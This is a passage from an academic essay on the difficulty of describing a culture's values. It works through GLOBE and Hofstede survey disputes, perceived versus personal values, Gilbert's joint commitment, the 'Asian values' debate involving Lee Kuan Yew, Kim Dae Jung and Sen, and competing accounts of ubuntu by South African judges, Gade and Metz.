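Hofstede thought the problem lay in the "as is" answers. He doubted that a manager in a local food company could compare his society with others, and thought the managers' descriptions of their societies were criticisms based on their ideals. Suppose two countries are equally orderly, but people in the first have higher standards of order. They put the ideal at 6 and rate their society 3, while people in the second put the ideal at 4 and rate their society 5. The correlation between ideals and ratings is negative,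 even though the amount of order is the same. Maseland and van Hoorn objected that such criticism would explain a gap between the two answers but not a consistently negative correlation. The example suggests that it can explain both, if people with higher standards judge more harshly.

Deciding between satiation and criticism requires knowing whether the managers described their societies accurately, and national wealth offers some evidence. Hofstede reanalysed GLOBE's scores and found that managers in richer countries reported more order and planning and wanted less of them. The factor combining these scores correlated at 0.75 with national income. Rich countries probably have more dependable rules, so the descriptions were at least partly true, which favours Maseland and van Hoorn.

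Other results fit Hofstede's view better. In the IBM surveys, the countries whose employees preferred a directive boss for themselves were also those where more agreed that employees in industry should take a greater part in management's decisions. People who simply had too much direction would not choose a directive boss. Hofstede distinguished the *desired*, what people want for themselves, from the *desirable*, what they think people in general ought to want, and he thought GLOBE's "should be" questions measured only the desirable. But the IBM results were again national averages, so the employees who wanted a directive boss may not have been the ones who called for participation.

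He also argued that the two positive correlations came from subjects everybody knows intimately, relations between men and women and between parents and children, while the seven negative ones came from abstract questions. The question about society's "requirements and instructions" is abstract, but the questions on humane orientation ask whether people are friendly and generous, which a manager can answer without a theory of society.

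GLOBE published correlations only between national averages. Taras and colleagues pointed out that nobody outside the team could therefore see whether, within one country, the managers who reported the least order also wanted the most. They also warned against reading too much into a correlation when nearly all countries agree. On humane orientation, the English-speaking samples rated their societies at 4.20 and wanted 5.40, and the Middle Eastern ones rated theirs at 4.36 and wanted 5.31. Both groups wanted a good deal more kindness, but someone who saw only the correlation of −0.32 might conclude that people in kind societies dislike kindness.

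Maseland and van Hoorn proposed asking people to imagine that their society no longer existed and to choose one of four others, ranging from very free and very unequal to not at all free and very equal. The question makes respondents trade one value against another, and it asks which state of affairs they prefer rather than what change they want. Maseland and van Hoorn admitted that respondents would still have their own country in mind.

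### What people think their neighbours value

The managers GLOBE surveyed described how people in their society behave. Other researchers have asked people what most others in their society *value*, and compared these "perceived values" with what the same people value themselves. *Perceived Cultural Importance and Actual Self-Importance of Values in Cultural Identification* (Wan, Chiu and colleagues, 2007) began with 66 white American students and 65 Chinese students in Hong Kong. Each student chose the ten most important of 18 values, nine individualist and nine collectivist, and then estimated what percentage of each of the two peoples would choose each value.

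The American students attributed individualism to Americans and collectivism to Hong Kong almost without exception. Their own choices fit this pattern less neatly, since they chose "striving for common good" more often than the Hong Kong students did, yet believed it mattered more in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong students thought 16 of the 18 values were more important to Americans. Everyone had to choose exactly ten values, so the true percentages of people choosing each value add up to 1,000 for each group, and one group can't lead on nearly all the values unless it is far behind on the rest. These students were evidently giving a general impression. Wan and colleagues suggest that they thought personal values of any kind mattered more to Americans, and social norms more to the Chinese.

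If students' own values differ from those they attribute to the general population, they may be right about both. The second study partly avoided this problem by asking 100 American psychology students to rate 56 values, first for themselves and then for "an average student at the university". The two sets of average ratings correlated at 0.68. Five values, including true friendship, success and freedom, were in the top ten of both lists. Family security, mature love, self-respect, meaning in life and loyalty made the top ten only when the students rated themselves. They thought the typical student cared more about pleasure, ambition and intelligence. They may have flattered themselves or misjudged the others, or psychology students, 78 of whom were women, may really have differed from the rest of the university.

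Wan and colleagues found that students whose own ratings resembled the *perceived* profile of the university felt more strongly that they belonged to its student culture (a correlation of 0.31). The correlation for resemblance to the *actual* average was 0.24, and when the researchers considered both together, only resemblance to the perceived profile was a significant predictor. This evidence is modest because the two correlations are close, the sample was small, and the two profiles together explained about a tenth of the variation in how strongly students identified with the student culture.

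*Intersubjective Culture* (Chiu, Gelfand and colleagues, 2010) collects similar results from other countries. Most Japanese in one survey expected other Japanese to put ties to others before independence, but more of them wanted to be independent themselves. Poles and Americans endorsed individualist and collectivist values equally, but Poles thought other Poles were collectivists and Americans thought other Americans were individualists. South Koreans described themselves as less collectivist than other South Koreans. In a representative sample, the average person can't be less collectivist than the average person, so either the self-descriptions or the descriptions of others must be wrong.

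A mistaken belief about what others value can persist because people act on it. Chiu and colleagues cite the Japanese proverb that nails that stick up get pounded down. In a village where everyone believes that the neighbours resent success, farmers will hide a good harvest because they depend on one another for water. Nobody boasts, so nobody finds out whether boasting would cause offence, and each farmer takes the general modesty as proof that the others value it. Each acts sensibly given what he expects of the others, even if no one minds success. Game theorists call such a pattern a Nash equilibrium. A visitor who asked what the village valued would hear "modesty" from everyone, but a confidential survey of the farmers' own values might find that none of them value it.

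### Terracciano's comparison of 49 cultures

A 2005 study of personality by Antonio Terracciano and colleagues makes perceived values look less trustworthy. The researchers asked nearly 4,000 people in 49 cultures to describe a typical member of their own culture on five broad traits, such as conscientiousness and extraversion. They compared the answers with the average scores of actual members, based on self-reports and ratings by people who knew them. People in the same culture largely agreed about what their compatriots were like, but their descriptions did not match the measured averages. For example, Americans thought the typical American very assertive and Canadians thought the typical Canadian rather submissive, but the two groups scored almost the same on assertiveness. Terracciano and colleagues concluded that beliefs about national character are unfounded stereotypes, which perhaps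 help to maintain a national identity.

This makes it harder to establish a profile's accuracy by collecting members' agreement. Tempels expected the Bantu to recognise themselves in his account, and van Beek took it seriously when the Dogon rejected Griaule's. Terracciano's respondents would presumably have recognised their compatriots in a profile that was wrong. However, the study was about traits, and people may be better judges of their neighbours' values, which come up in praise, blame and argument. The correlation of 0.68 among the American psychology students suggests that they had some knowledge of each other's values, although it comes from comparing 56 values within one university rather than comparing countries.

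The personality scores may also have been at fault. In a 2008 study that Chiu and colleagues report, Steven Heine and others found that a people's *reputation* for conscientiousness among its own members predicted how fast its postal clerks worked and how accurate its public clocks were. Neither self-ratings nor ratings by acquaintances predicted this. The reference-group effect, which Heine had described earlier, could have distorted both kinds of rating, because a punctual man among punctual people does not stand out, even to his friends. But respondents may also have inferred their compatriots' character from the clocks and the post, which depend on money and organisation as well as on conscientious people.

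Chiu and colleagues similarly defend perceived values against critics who had called them "collective fallacies". They argue that people's perceptions agree with the institutions they live under. Poles who think other Poles are collectivists may be describing their country's schools, laws and family customs correctly, but they would still be wrong about what other Poles personally want.

### The sum of members' values, or a joint commitment

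If most Japanese people don't value harmony, we can treat the statement "the Japanese value harmony" as a mistake or as a claim about something other than individuals. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has defended the second option since the 1980s. She objects to what she calls a summative account, on which a group believes or values something if all or most of its members do, because a group can hold a view that few of its members hold. For example, a literary society may settle on an interpretation of a poem after an evening's discussion, even though most of those present went along with it so they could go home.

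In her account, a group values something when its members are jointly committed to upholding that value as a body. They become committed when they openly express their readiness to be committed together, and this is common knowledge among them. They need not vote or say anything formal. Afterwards, no member can cancel the commitment alone, and each has the standing to rebuke another who acts or speaks against it. A member who announces that "we" think the opposite wrongs the others, even if they privately do think it.

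Perceived values alone don't amount to joint commitment. In another study that Wan and colleagues describe, most first-year students believed that other students enjoyed drinking, though few enjoyed it themselves. They misjudged one another and conformed. They would have been jointly committed only if they had also treated drinking as something "we" do here, so that a student who stayed sober owed the others an explanation.

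The two accounts call for different evidence. A confidential questionnaire suits the summative account because it removes the pressure to give the respectable answer. On Gilbert's account, that pressure is part of what a researcher wants to observe, so the researcher would look for rebukes, apologies, excuses and things that people cannot say in public without being challenged. Tempels often heard people condemn things that, as he admitted, many of them did. Their condemnation was poor evidence of what most individuals wanted, but it would be fairly good evidence of a joint commitment if those who heard it accepted the reproach.

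Wan and colleagues open their article with the American Declaration of Independence, whose signers claimed in 1776 that "we" hold certain truths to be self-evident. The signers had no survey, and Wan and colleagues conclude that they were stating what they *perceived* Americans to value. On Gilbert's view, the signers may instead have been committing a people to those values and giving later Americans grounds to rebuke one another. Whether they succeeded depends on who had openly joined in, and neither enslaved people nor the many colonists who remained loyal to the king had done so.

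This is also the main difficulty in applying Gilbert's account to a nation. The members of a literary society can all see one another assent. In a country of 100 million, a government can announce the nation's values and take silence for agreement, though people may be silent because they are afraid or weren't listening. Gilbert allows that large populations can be jointly committed, but anyone who claims that a particular people is has to show how its members expressed their readiness to commit.

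### Schwartz on culture outside the individual

Shalom Schwartz, who wrote the list of 56 values that Wan and colleagues used, also locates culture outside individuals, but still measures it by averaging their answers. He describes a society's culture as a latent system of values, which researchers have to infer from its effects. Individuals experience it as a "press", the steady pressure they get from schools, laws, newspapers and parents. A child in a school that ranks its pupils every week feels this pressure to compete whether or not she comes to like competing.

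Schwartz had an empirical reason for separating culture from shared values. In his data, people in the same country disagreed widely about most values. The differences between individuals were much larger than those between countries, so most countries would hardly have a culture if culture consisted of the values their people share.

Schwartz's case for averages assumes that everyone in a society is exposed to roughly the same cultural press but responds differently because of temperament and experience. Suppose the press towards obedience is 5 on some scale, and five people's own ratings differ from it by +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2. The personal differences cancel out, and the average is 5, which is the influence all five share. On this view, a mean can be informative even if nobody holds it, because it isn't meant to describe a typical person. He surveyed schoolteachers and students, each group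 in more than fifty countries, and chose teachers partly because they pass values on. The countries came out in a similar order for different kinds of respondents, as one would expect if each group's average reflected the same national culture.

The inference fails if the personal differences don't cancel out. In a country divided between religious and secular communities with their own schools, each half may live under different cultural pressures, and the average then describes neither. People may also react against the pressure. Pupils drilled in obedience for ten years may come out wanting freedom, and the average rating for obedience would then be lowest where the pressure was greatest. The negative correlations in GLOBE could be a sign of such a reaction, if its managers described their societies correctly. Schwartz's questions are less prone to this problem because they ask how important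 a value is as a guiding principle in the respondent's own life, but Maseland and van Hoorn would expect scarcity to affect those answers too.

A researcher can check the inference by examining the sources of cultural pressure, such as school rules, laws, advertisements and the stories people tell children. If these promote the same values as the average survey answers, the average is probably a fair guide to the culture. If they promote opposing values, the survey may have recorded people's wish to get away from that pressure.

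## "Asian values": governments, their critics and the surveys

According to Schwartz, people experience their culture partly as pressure from schools and laws. Singapore's government applied such pressure deliberately when it drew up five national values in 1991 and had schools teach them. Over the next few years, several Asian governments, and above all Singapore's former prime minister Lee Kuan Yew, argued that their peoples put order, family and community ahead of individual rights, and that the West should stop pressing its political system on them. Their best-known opponents were also Asian, so being an insider could not establish which side was right about Asians or who was entitled to speak for them.

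### Three official statements

Goh Chok Tong, then first deputy prime minister, proposed a "national ideology" in October 1988. According to Singapore's National Library Board (2004), he feared that Western influence was turning Singaporeans from communitarianism to individualism, which would weaken the country's cohesion and competitiveness. A committee under Lee Hsien Loong, a minister and Lee Kuan Yew's son, asked ethnic and religious groups to comment. The government then gave Parliament a white paper that set out five "Shared Values". In their final form, these are the nation before its separate communities and society before the self; the family as the basic unit of society; community support and respect for the individual; consensus rather than conflict; and racial and religious harmony.

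Parliament debated the list for two days and changed two items. It reworded the fourth, "Consensus instead of contention", because some members worried that it would discourage dissent. Others thought the individual got too little attention, so Parliament added "respect" to the third. The committee had left out democracy and meritocracy because it wanted values that governed relations between the individual and society. The Los Angeles Times' *Singapore Sets Values as Moral Anchor* reported at the time that Parliament had not made the values enforceable. Members suggested a song and a monument, but the government settled on moral education classes.

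The list is an odd description of Singaporeans, because Goh had asked for it on the ground that they were drifting away from such values. It was partly a record of what the government thought an older generation had valued, and partly a plan for the next one. In the Ministry of Culture, Community and Youth's *Response to parliamentary question on the relevance of our shared values*, Lawrence Wong, then acting minister for culture, spoke of values that Singaporeans of all races and faiths "could subscribe to and live by". That wording can include values they don't yet hold. As prime minister in 2025 he called for a "we first" society, which he would have had little reason to do if Singaporeans already put society above self. *Want a we first society* (Thomas and Lee, 2025) traced the idea back to the white paper.

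In the spring of 1993, Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for a United Nations conference on human rights. The 34 states ranged from Cyprus and Syria to Japan and Samoa. They adopted the *Bangkok Declaration* (United Nations, 1993), which they said contained "the aspirations and commitments of the Asian region". The declaration does not use the phrase "Asian values". The governments agreed that human rights are universal and that nothing justifies violating them. They also asked the world to bear in mind "national and regional particularities", and objected to "the imposition of incompatible values" without naming any.

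The governments did not all agree, according to Walsh's (1993) *UN World Conference on Human Rights*, written for an Australian aid council that was critical of the declaration. Malaysia wanted a balance between the rights of the individual and those of the community. Indonesia's delegate asked how people could express opinions freely if they were illiterate, an argument from poverty that would apply equally in poor countries outside Asia, such as Bolivia. Japan dissented from parts of the text. Its delegate denied that concern about grave violations was interference, and wanted aid to depend on respect for human rights.

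Lee Kuan Yew made much bolder claims about culture in *Culture Is Destiny*, Fareed Zakaria's 1994 interview with him for the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. He did not believe in "an Asian model as such" and spoke of East Asia, by which he meant Korea, Japan, China and Vietnam. He said people there see the individual as part of a family and then of a wider society, and a ruler does not try to provide what the family provides best. He quoted a Chinese maxim, *xiushen qijia zhiguo pingtianxia*, which he explained as cultivating yourself, looking after your family and looking after your country, so that all is peaceful under heaven. "We have a whole people immersed in these beliefs," he added. He also said he would give two votes to men over forty with families. He presented this as a personal opinion, but he described his view of the family as "widely shared in East Asia".

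As the interview ended, Lee handed Zakaria three pages from a book by the American scholar John Fairbank to show how alien Confucian culture is to the West. Lee was relying on an outsider's description of his own civilisation, much as the guides in Sanga relied on Griaule's. Zakaria was unpersuaded, and remarked that when East Asia was poor, scholars such as Max Weber had blamed Confucianism for its poverty, and that most of the qualities Lee admired had once been common in the West.

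### Other insiders

Just before the governments' meeting, about 240 people from 110 non-governmental organisations in Asia and the Pacific held their own in Bangkok. Their declaration, which Walsh reprints, states that universal human rights standards "are rooted in many cultures". They wanted to learn from those cultures, but would not tolerate customs that violated accepted rights, including women's rights. The governments also affirmed universal rights, so the two declarations disagree most sharply over who may judge a government that violates them. The ministers stressed sovereignty and non-interference, while the activists denied that defending human rights could encroach on sovereignty. HURIGHTS OSAKA's later *Our Common Humanity Asian Human Rights Charter* (1998) calls "Asian values" "a thin disguise" for authoritarianism.

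Kim Dae Jung, a South Korean opposition leader whom a military court had once sentenced to death, answered Lee in the same journal. In *Is Culture Destiny?*, Kim (1994) called Lee's view of Asian cultures unsupportable and "self-serving". He first argued that East Asian governments intruded on private life more than Western ones did, rather than leaving it to the family. South Korea required every household to attend monthly neighbourhood meetings, and Singapore regulated chewing gum and spitting.

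Kim then disputed how the tradition itself had been described. The Chinese philosopher Meng-tzu (Mencius) had ranked the people first, the country second and the king third, and taught that people could overthrow a king who governed badly. Confucian scholars learned that they had a duty to remonstrate with an erring monarch. Tonghak, a Korean religion whose teaching was that "man is heaven", inspired nearly half a million peasants to revolt in 1894. Some of Kim's history is strained. The right to overthrow a bad king is very different from the right to vote him out. Kim also credits the civil service examinations with guaranteeing equal opportunity, yet by his own account the candidates came from an aristocratic class that made up little more than a tenth of the population.

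Kim quoted the same maxim as Lee. Lee took it to mean that people should start with self-reliance and not expect the government to solve their problems. Kim thought it emphasised the role of government and the moral duty of the ruling elite, down to the management of water and forests. The maxim allows both readings because it lists what to put in order, from the self to the world, but doesn't specify how much of this the state should do.

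In *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected first to treating Asia as a unit. He pointed out that about 60 per cent of the world's people live there, and he thought no set of basic values distinguished them from everyone else. Even single countries are hard to summarise. The almanac he used listed 112 million Shintoists and 93 million Buddhists in Japan, which had a population of 124 million, so at least 81 million people must have counted as both.

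Sen admitted that diversity alone does not refute Lee, because cultures that differ in most ways might still share a distrust of freedom. To test this, he broke the modern idea of freedom into parts, including the belief that personal freedom is valuable and the belief that everybody should have it. Aristotle defended the first but denied freedom to slaves and women, so the West did not always have the whole idea either. Sen then looked for these parts in Asia. In the third century BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka, horrified by the slaughter in his conquest of Kalinga, used stone inscriptions to tell people to respect other sects. He extended this tolerance to the forest tribes.

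Confucius valued obedience less than Lee's admirers supposed. When asked how to serve a prince, he said that one should tell him the truth even if it offends him. When a governor boasted of a man so upright that he had denounced his own father for stealing a sheep, Confucius replied that among his people fathers and sons covered up for each other, and that this was integrity. The Singaporean list puts society before self and also treats the family as the basic unit of society. The story shows that these two values can conflict, because a son who hides his father's theft serves the family at society's expense.

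Sen found support for freedom in Asian traditions without claiming that Confucius was a democrat. Like Odera Oruka's search for independent thinkers, his method can refute the claim that no such support existed, but it can't show how much influence that support had. Ashoka's edicts are good evidence of what an emperor wanted his subjects to value, but they don't show whether his subjects came to value it.

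### What surveys found and what they could refute

Lee's phrase "widely shared" is a claim about living people, so researchers can test it by asking them. In *Authority Orientations and Democratic Attitudes* (2005), Russell Dalton and Nhu-Ngoc Ong used the World Values Survey, which usually covers a thousand or more adults per country, to compare East Asian countries with Western democracies around the Pacific. They tested whether East Asians were more deferential to authority and whether deference made people less favourable to democracy. The survey's questions on authority include whether children should learn obedience and whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Dalton and Ong found no consistent divide between East and West on deference. Support for democracy was broad in East Asia, and deference did little to explain who supported it.

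Japanese respondents have been among the least likely in the world to welcome greater respect for authority, which is hard to reconcile with Lee's view that the region prizes it. But this is only one question, and the translation may have affected the answers.

A defender of Lee could accept these results as a snapshot and still expect Asian culture to keep education and prosperity from making people as individualistic as in the West. Welzel examined this argument in *The Asian Values Thesis Revisited* (2011), also with the World Values Survey. He found that in both East and West, emancipative values rise with education and the spread of knowledge, and people who hold these values tend to understand democracy in liberal terms. He used his own disputed index, but the objection about unequal intercepts matters less here than for a ranking of countries. If a national habit raises everyone's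 answers by a point, the gap between the educated and the uneducated in that country stays the same.

People under an authoritarian government may not trust an interviewer, which further weakens both studies. Nearly everyone also approves of the word "democracy", including people who would be content with a competent government that nobody could remove.

Suppose a better survey asked Singaporeans to choose between their own careers and the needs of society, and 70 per cent chose their careers. This would refute the claim that most Singaporeans put society above self, but not the claim that Confucian tradition *admires* people who do. Loving one's enemies is a Christian ideal, even though few Christians do it. Goh would even have welcomed the figure as proof that he was right to worry. To learn what a tradition's ideals are, a researcher has to read its texts and observe what its teachers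 teach and whom its members praise. Kim and Sen had as good a case from the texts as Lee did.

If Lee had fallen back on the ideal, he could no longer have supported his political conclusion, that Americans should not foist their system on societies "in which it will not work". Whether elections and a free press work in Korea depends on how Koreans behave now, whatever their ancestors admired. The surveys are therefore relevant to the most important part of his argument. They don't settle it, since people can say they want democracy and still run it badly. A survey in Lee's favour wouldn't have settled it either, because someone who ranks order above every other value may still want a vote.

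### How someone comes to speak for Asia

Even an accurate account of Asian values would have left open who was entitled to give it on Asians' behalf. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff argued that speaking *about* a group is hard to separate from speaking *for* it, because a description affects how other people treat the group. Lee could have said that he was only describing East Asians, but a Western minister who believed him might have stopped asking about political prisoners. The prisoners would then have lost that attention because of a description they had no chance to correct.

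Alcoff rejected the remedy of having everybody speak only for their own group, or only for themselves. People belong to many groups at once, so it is unclear which membership would count. Merton had raised the same difficulty about knowledge. And if everyone with an audience keeps quiet out of scruple, people without one may be worse off. She thought that would-be speakers should examine why they want to speak and how their own position affects what they say, be answerable to the people concerned, and consider the likely effects of their words. Her essay opens with a white Canadian author who had written first-person accounts of Native women's lives. Native writers asked her to "move over" because her books were making it harder for them to be heard, and she agreed.

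Wendy Salkin, in *Speaking for Others* (2024), explains how people acquire such a role without an election. On her account, someone becomes an informal political representative when an audience treats that person as speaking for a group. If a reporter asks one shopkeeper what the neighbourhood thinks of a new road, and the council acts on the article, the shopkeeper has represented the neighbourhood, perhaps without wanting to or even knowing it. The audience has given her power over her neighbours, and Salkin thinks this power brings duties. The shopkeeper should find out what her neighbours want, tell them what she is saying in their name, tolerate their criticism and press for their fair treatment. The neighbours can strengthen her position by authorising her, but she can represent them before they do.

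Singapore's ministers had been elected, and they had consulted community groups on the Shared Values and accepted changes from Parliament, which is more than Tempels or Hofstede did for the peoples they described. But the governing party, the PAP, had won 80 of the 81 seats in 1988 with about 63 per cent of the vote, so its mandate was weaker than its majority suggested. *Singapore ranks how high in trust?* (2012), from the opposition Singapore Democrats, derided the values as "usual PAP propaganda but on steroids".

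No one had elected Lee to speak for Koreans, Japanese, Chinese or Vietnamese. In Salkin's terms he was their informal representative, and his audience was largely Western. Zakaria introduced him with tributes from Henry Kissinger and Richard Nixon, and Kim said he was replying because world leaders esteemed Lee and the journal was prestigious. Lee did little of what Salkin would ask of an informal representative. For instance, he brought up the students who had protested at Tiananmen without saying what they had wanted, and predicted that a government of theirs would have made China "something worse than the Soviet Union". Kim published in the same American journal and wrote just as freely about Asia and "the aspirations of its people". South Koreans elected him president three years later, which gave him standing to speak for them but did not make his 1994 article more accurate.

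The activists in Bangkok were not elected either. The UN Centre for Human Rights had invited 294 organisations from the region to the governments' meeting, and governments blocked only three. The activists said their own gathering represented women, children, workers and indigenous peoples, and wrote that human rights defenders "voice the interests of the people". But a rice farmer in Java could fairly ask whether any of them had consulted her. At the governments' meeting, Chandra Muzaffar, who directed an organisation in Malaysia, accused some of the groups of betraying human rights by attending only to civil and political ones. The groups had already answered part of this criticism, since their declaration also covers hunger, land and wages.

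Consultation is harder for activists whose government bans meetings, and a minister in that government has little standing to complain that they haven't consulted people. The activists also needed a mandate less than Lee did for much of what they said. Anyone who reports that Asians value order, or that they value freedom, has to know what a great many people think, but activists can demand that the police stop torturing suspects without showing that most people agree. The suspects' own consent is a better justification for that demand than a majority's. The activists went beyond such demands when they implied that "the people" shared their whole programme, including its hostility to export-led growth, which millions of Asians had reason to like.

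### Moody-Adams on reporting a culture's morality

Lee and Kim knew the same tradition, quoted the same maxim and drew opposite lessons from it. The American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams offered a general explanation for such disputes in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), where she argued that it is doubtful whether anyone can simply report a culture's morality. An anthropologist has to learn what a people consider right by asking or watching its members, and they disagree. Choosing whose word to accept means deciding who has moral authority in that society, and the members disagree about that too. A person who explains "what we believe" is usually also recommending a way to live, and playing down neighbours who live differently.

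On this view, Lee's mistake was to present one position in an argument among East Asians as their shared view. Kim sometimes did the same with the opposing position.

This dispute is a problem for moral relativism. In its simplest cultural form, relativism holds that an act is wrong for the members of a culture if their culture's morality forbids it. To apply this rule, somebody first has to say what that morality is. Suppose a Singaporean of Chinese descent publishes an attack on a minister. By Lee's account of her tradition, she has put herself above an orderly society, but by Kim's she has done the duty of a Confucian scholar. Telling her to follow her culture doesn't help, because Lee and Kim disagree about what it requires. If the relativist sides with Lee because Lee was in power, the theory becomes a rule of obedience to governments. If the relativist goes by surveys of what most people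 think, any reformer is wrong until a majority agrees with her.

Relativists also argue for their theory by pointing to deep moral disagreement between cultures. This argument requires trustworthy reports of at least two moralities. If the disputes within each culture resemble the disputes between them, the evidence for a special gulf between cultures is much weaker. Moody-Adams's argument removes one support for relativism, but it doesn't prove that a universal morality exists, and relativists can look for other supports.

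A relativist can reasonably reply that English law exists and differs from French law, even though lawyers disagree about it all the time. A culture's morality might likewise be definite in most places and disputed at the edges. Some matters are settled, since no faction in Singapore defends murdering one's parents. The comparison is less helpful where members are divided, because courts can end an argument about English law and a morality usually has no equivalent. Singapore's government tried to issue something like a ruling in its white paper, but people continued to disagree.

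A relativist can also stop treating whole cultures as the right unit. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman tied moral judgments to the understandings that people have actually accepted with one another, which may hold only within a small group. This version avoids Moody-Adams's objection, because a small group of people who agree is much easier to describe than a civilisation. But such a relativist can no longer say anything about what is right "for Asians". The smaller the group, the closer the theory comes to the view that each person is right by his or her own standards.

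David Wong, an American philosopher who has written extensively on Confucian ethics, accepts that there are large moral traditions but expects disagreement within them. He thinks that most moralities share much the same values, such as loyalty, fairness and personal freedom, but differ in which they put first when the values conflict. More than one order of priority can be acceptable, but not every one. The theory requires only evidence that people have lived by different priorities and had reasons for them, not a single account of what "the Chinese" believe. It would allow a community to put its common good before individual rights. But Wong also argues that a Confucian who cares about the common good has reason to protect dissent, because rulers make mistakes and people must be free to tell them so.

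## Ubuntu: philosophers, courts, ordinary speakers and survey scores

The politicians negotiating the end of apartheid in South Africa included ubuntu in the epilogue of the 1993 interim constitution, which declared "a need for ubuntu but not for victimization" without explaining the word. It belongs to the Nguni languages, including Zulu and Xhosa, and people usually translate it as "humanness" or "humanity". Judges, philosophers and many other South Africans have since explained its meaning, and they disagree about matters as serious as whether a community may kill a murderer. Hofstede's data seem to contradict most of their explanations, because he scored South Africa as fairly individualist.

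### The Constitutional Court

In *S v Makwanyane* (1995), the new Constitutional Court struck down the death penalty for murder, and several judges appealed to ubuntu. One judge, quoted by the Danish philosopher Christian Gade in *Ubuntu and Restorative Justice* (2013), wrote that a "spontaneous call" had arisen in parts of the community for "a return to ubuntu". Justice Yvonne Mokgoro wrote that human rights come from the inherent dignity of the person, and that ubuntu contains much the same idea. In a later case the Court called ubuntu "part of the deep cultural heritage of the majority of the population".

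The constitution gave the judges authority to decide what it meant, but no special knowledge of what most South Africans valued, and they did not claim that a poll would have supported them. In the main judgment, Arthur Chaskalson, the Court's president, was willing to assume that most South Africans wanted the death penalty for extreme cases of murder, but he held that public opinion could not replace the Court's duty to interpret the constitution. A judge could accept this and still consider ubuntu the heritage of the majority, if she meant an ideal that people admire and often fall short of. The call for a "return" suggests this meaning, because it implies that something has been lost. Goh had wanted a national ideology for Singapore for a similar reason.

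A court can also give a word a legal meaning that ordinary speakers don't share. In English contract law, "consideration" means what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise, not thoughtfulness. If South African judges settle on a meaning for ubuntu, it will be binding in their courts even if no ordinary Zulu speaker uses the word that way.

### Gade's search and interviews

Gade found the word "ubuntu" in print as early as 1846. Until about the middle of the twentieth century, every definition he found described a human quality, and every author was of European descent. The first African author he found was Kagame, who translated the word as "liberality" in his 1956 book on Rwandan philosophy. The Xhosa novelist A. C. Jordan used it soon afterwards and explained it as generosity and respect for people whatever their position.

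Definitions of ubuntu as a philosophy, an ethic or a worldview came later. Many writers now explain it with the proverb *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons", but Gade found nobody doing so before the 1990s. He suggests that the idea of interconnected persons may have developed then because people could use it against apartheid's ideology of separation. His evidence covers only printed sources, and Zulu speakers could have linked the proverb with the word for centuries before anyone printed the connection. Still, a writer who presents the link as ancient needs evidence. In 2011 the Constitutional Court listed Gade's history among three articles for readers to consult on ubuntu, so Gade, who is Danish, may now influence how South African judges understand the heritage of the majority.

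Between 2008 and 2010 Gade also asked South Africans of African descent what ubuntu was, and collected answers from more than fifty people in interviews, conversations and emails. They included victims of apartheid violence from a support group in Cape Town and former members of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which had offered amnesty to people who told the whole truth about their political crimes. A Zulu prince living in Denmark introduced him to members of the royal house, traditional leaders and politicians, and he wrote to academics and civil servants. He compared himself to a fisherman who throws his net into different waters to catch different fish, and he makes no claim about how common any of the ideas is. The method suits collecting a range of ideas, but the people he reached were not a cross-section of black South Africans, and those involved with the commission had probably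 thought more than most about forgiveness.

Gade sorted the answers into two clusters. In the first, ubuntu is a moral quality of a person. Cecil Mlanjeni, a victim of apartheid violence, said that if a stranger is lost in your area, you show him the road or find someone to drive him, and make sure he feels safe. Cecilia Hlokofa, who lost her husband in an attack in which her own arm was broken, said in Xhosa that if someone wronged her and did not apologise, she should stay calm and be apologetic herself. Her interpreter added, "You have to forgive!", and she agreed that this was what she meant. It probably was, although the interpreter was the one who introduced the word "forgive".

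In the second cluster, ubuntu is a philosophy, an ethic, a worldview or a fact, according to which persons are interconnected. Bongani Finca, a former commissioner, said that people are what they are because of others, so a person breaks when the community does. Khoza Mgojo, another former commissioner, added that someone who does wrong therefore shames the whole group. A cruel man has no ubuntu if the word means kindness, but he is as much a part of it as everyone else if it means the fact that people depend on one another. Gade noticed that some speakers gave both kinds of answer.

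Gade then asked who counts as a person (*umuntu*, plural *abantu*). Several informants said that all human beings do. But the newspaper columnist Fred Khumalo recalled in a speech that in the Zulu township of his childhood, *abantu* meant black people and whites were something else, though nobody resented them. One of Gade's informants said this usage arose because white cruelty had made Africans doubt that such people were human. The Zulu politician Mangosuthu Buthelezi blamed the apartheid government, which had made "Bantu" its official word for black people.

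Others thought that people could lose their personhood by behaving badly. Bhekithemba Mchunu, a Zulu prince who advises traditional leaders, insisted that people of every colour are *abantu*. But he also said that villagers regard a murderer or rapist as an animal, and that some would kill such a man "for the sake of protecting ubuntu" if no traditional leader were there to calm them. The Constitutional Court had cited the same value against executions. Mchunu did not say that he approved of such killings.

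### Metz's principle of harmony

Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher working in Johannesburg, had a different aim from Gade's. He wanted a single principle that would explain what makes actions right or wrong and that was rooted in the values of the mostly black, Bantu-speaking peoples of sub-Saharan Africa. His article "Toward an African Moral Theory" came out in 2007, and a revised version appears in *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (Ukpokolo, 2017).

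He began with twelve moral judgments. He thinks Africans and Westerners accept six of them about equally, for example that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money or to break a promise for a trivial gain. The other six, which he thinks are more common among Africans, are that it is at least somewhat wrong to decide policy without seeking consensus; make retribution a central aim of criminal justice; create wealth mainly through competition; distribute wealth mainly by individual rights instead of need; ignore other people and the community's customs; and fail to marry and have children.

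Metz then tested six principles, found in or suggested by the literature, against the twelve judgments. One of them, which he considers the dominant interpretation, is that people should realise their nature as social beings. Suppose a woman will die without a new kidney and nobody will give her one. She can relate well to others in the long run only if she stays alive, so the principle seems to permit her to kill someone for a kidney. Adding a ban on violating rights would prevent this, but Metz still objects that the principle gives the wrong reason for helping people. Under it, she should help her neighbour in order to become a better person herself. He thinks the better reason is that the neighbour would benefit.

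Metz preferred a principle based on Desmond Tutu's statement that social harmony is the greatest good. He divided harmony into shared identity and good will. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we" and pursue common ends together. They have good will when they care about one another and act for one another's sake. The managers and workers of a firm may share an identity with little good will. Two strangers in separate rooms who repeatedly press buttons to send each other meals have good will but no shared identity. Harmony requires both, as in a friendship or a loving family. On Metz's principle, an action is right insofar as it promotes a shared identity grounded on good will, and wrong insofar as it fails to do so and encourages division and ill will. He added that the theory needs limits on creating discord now for the sake of more harmony later.

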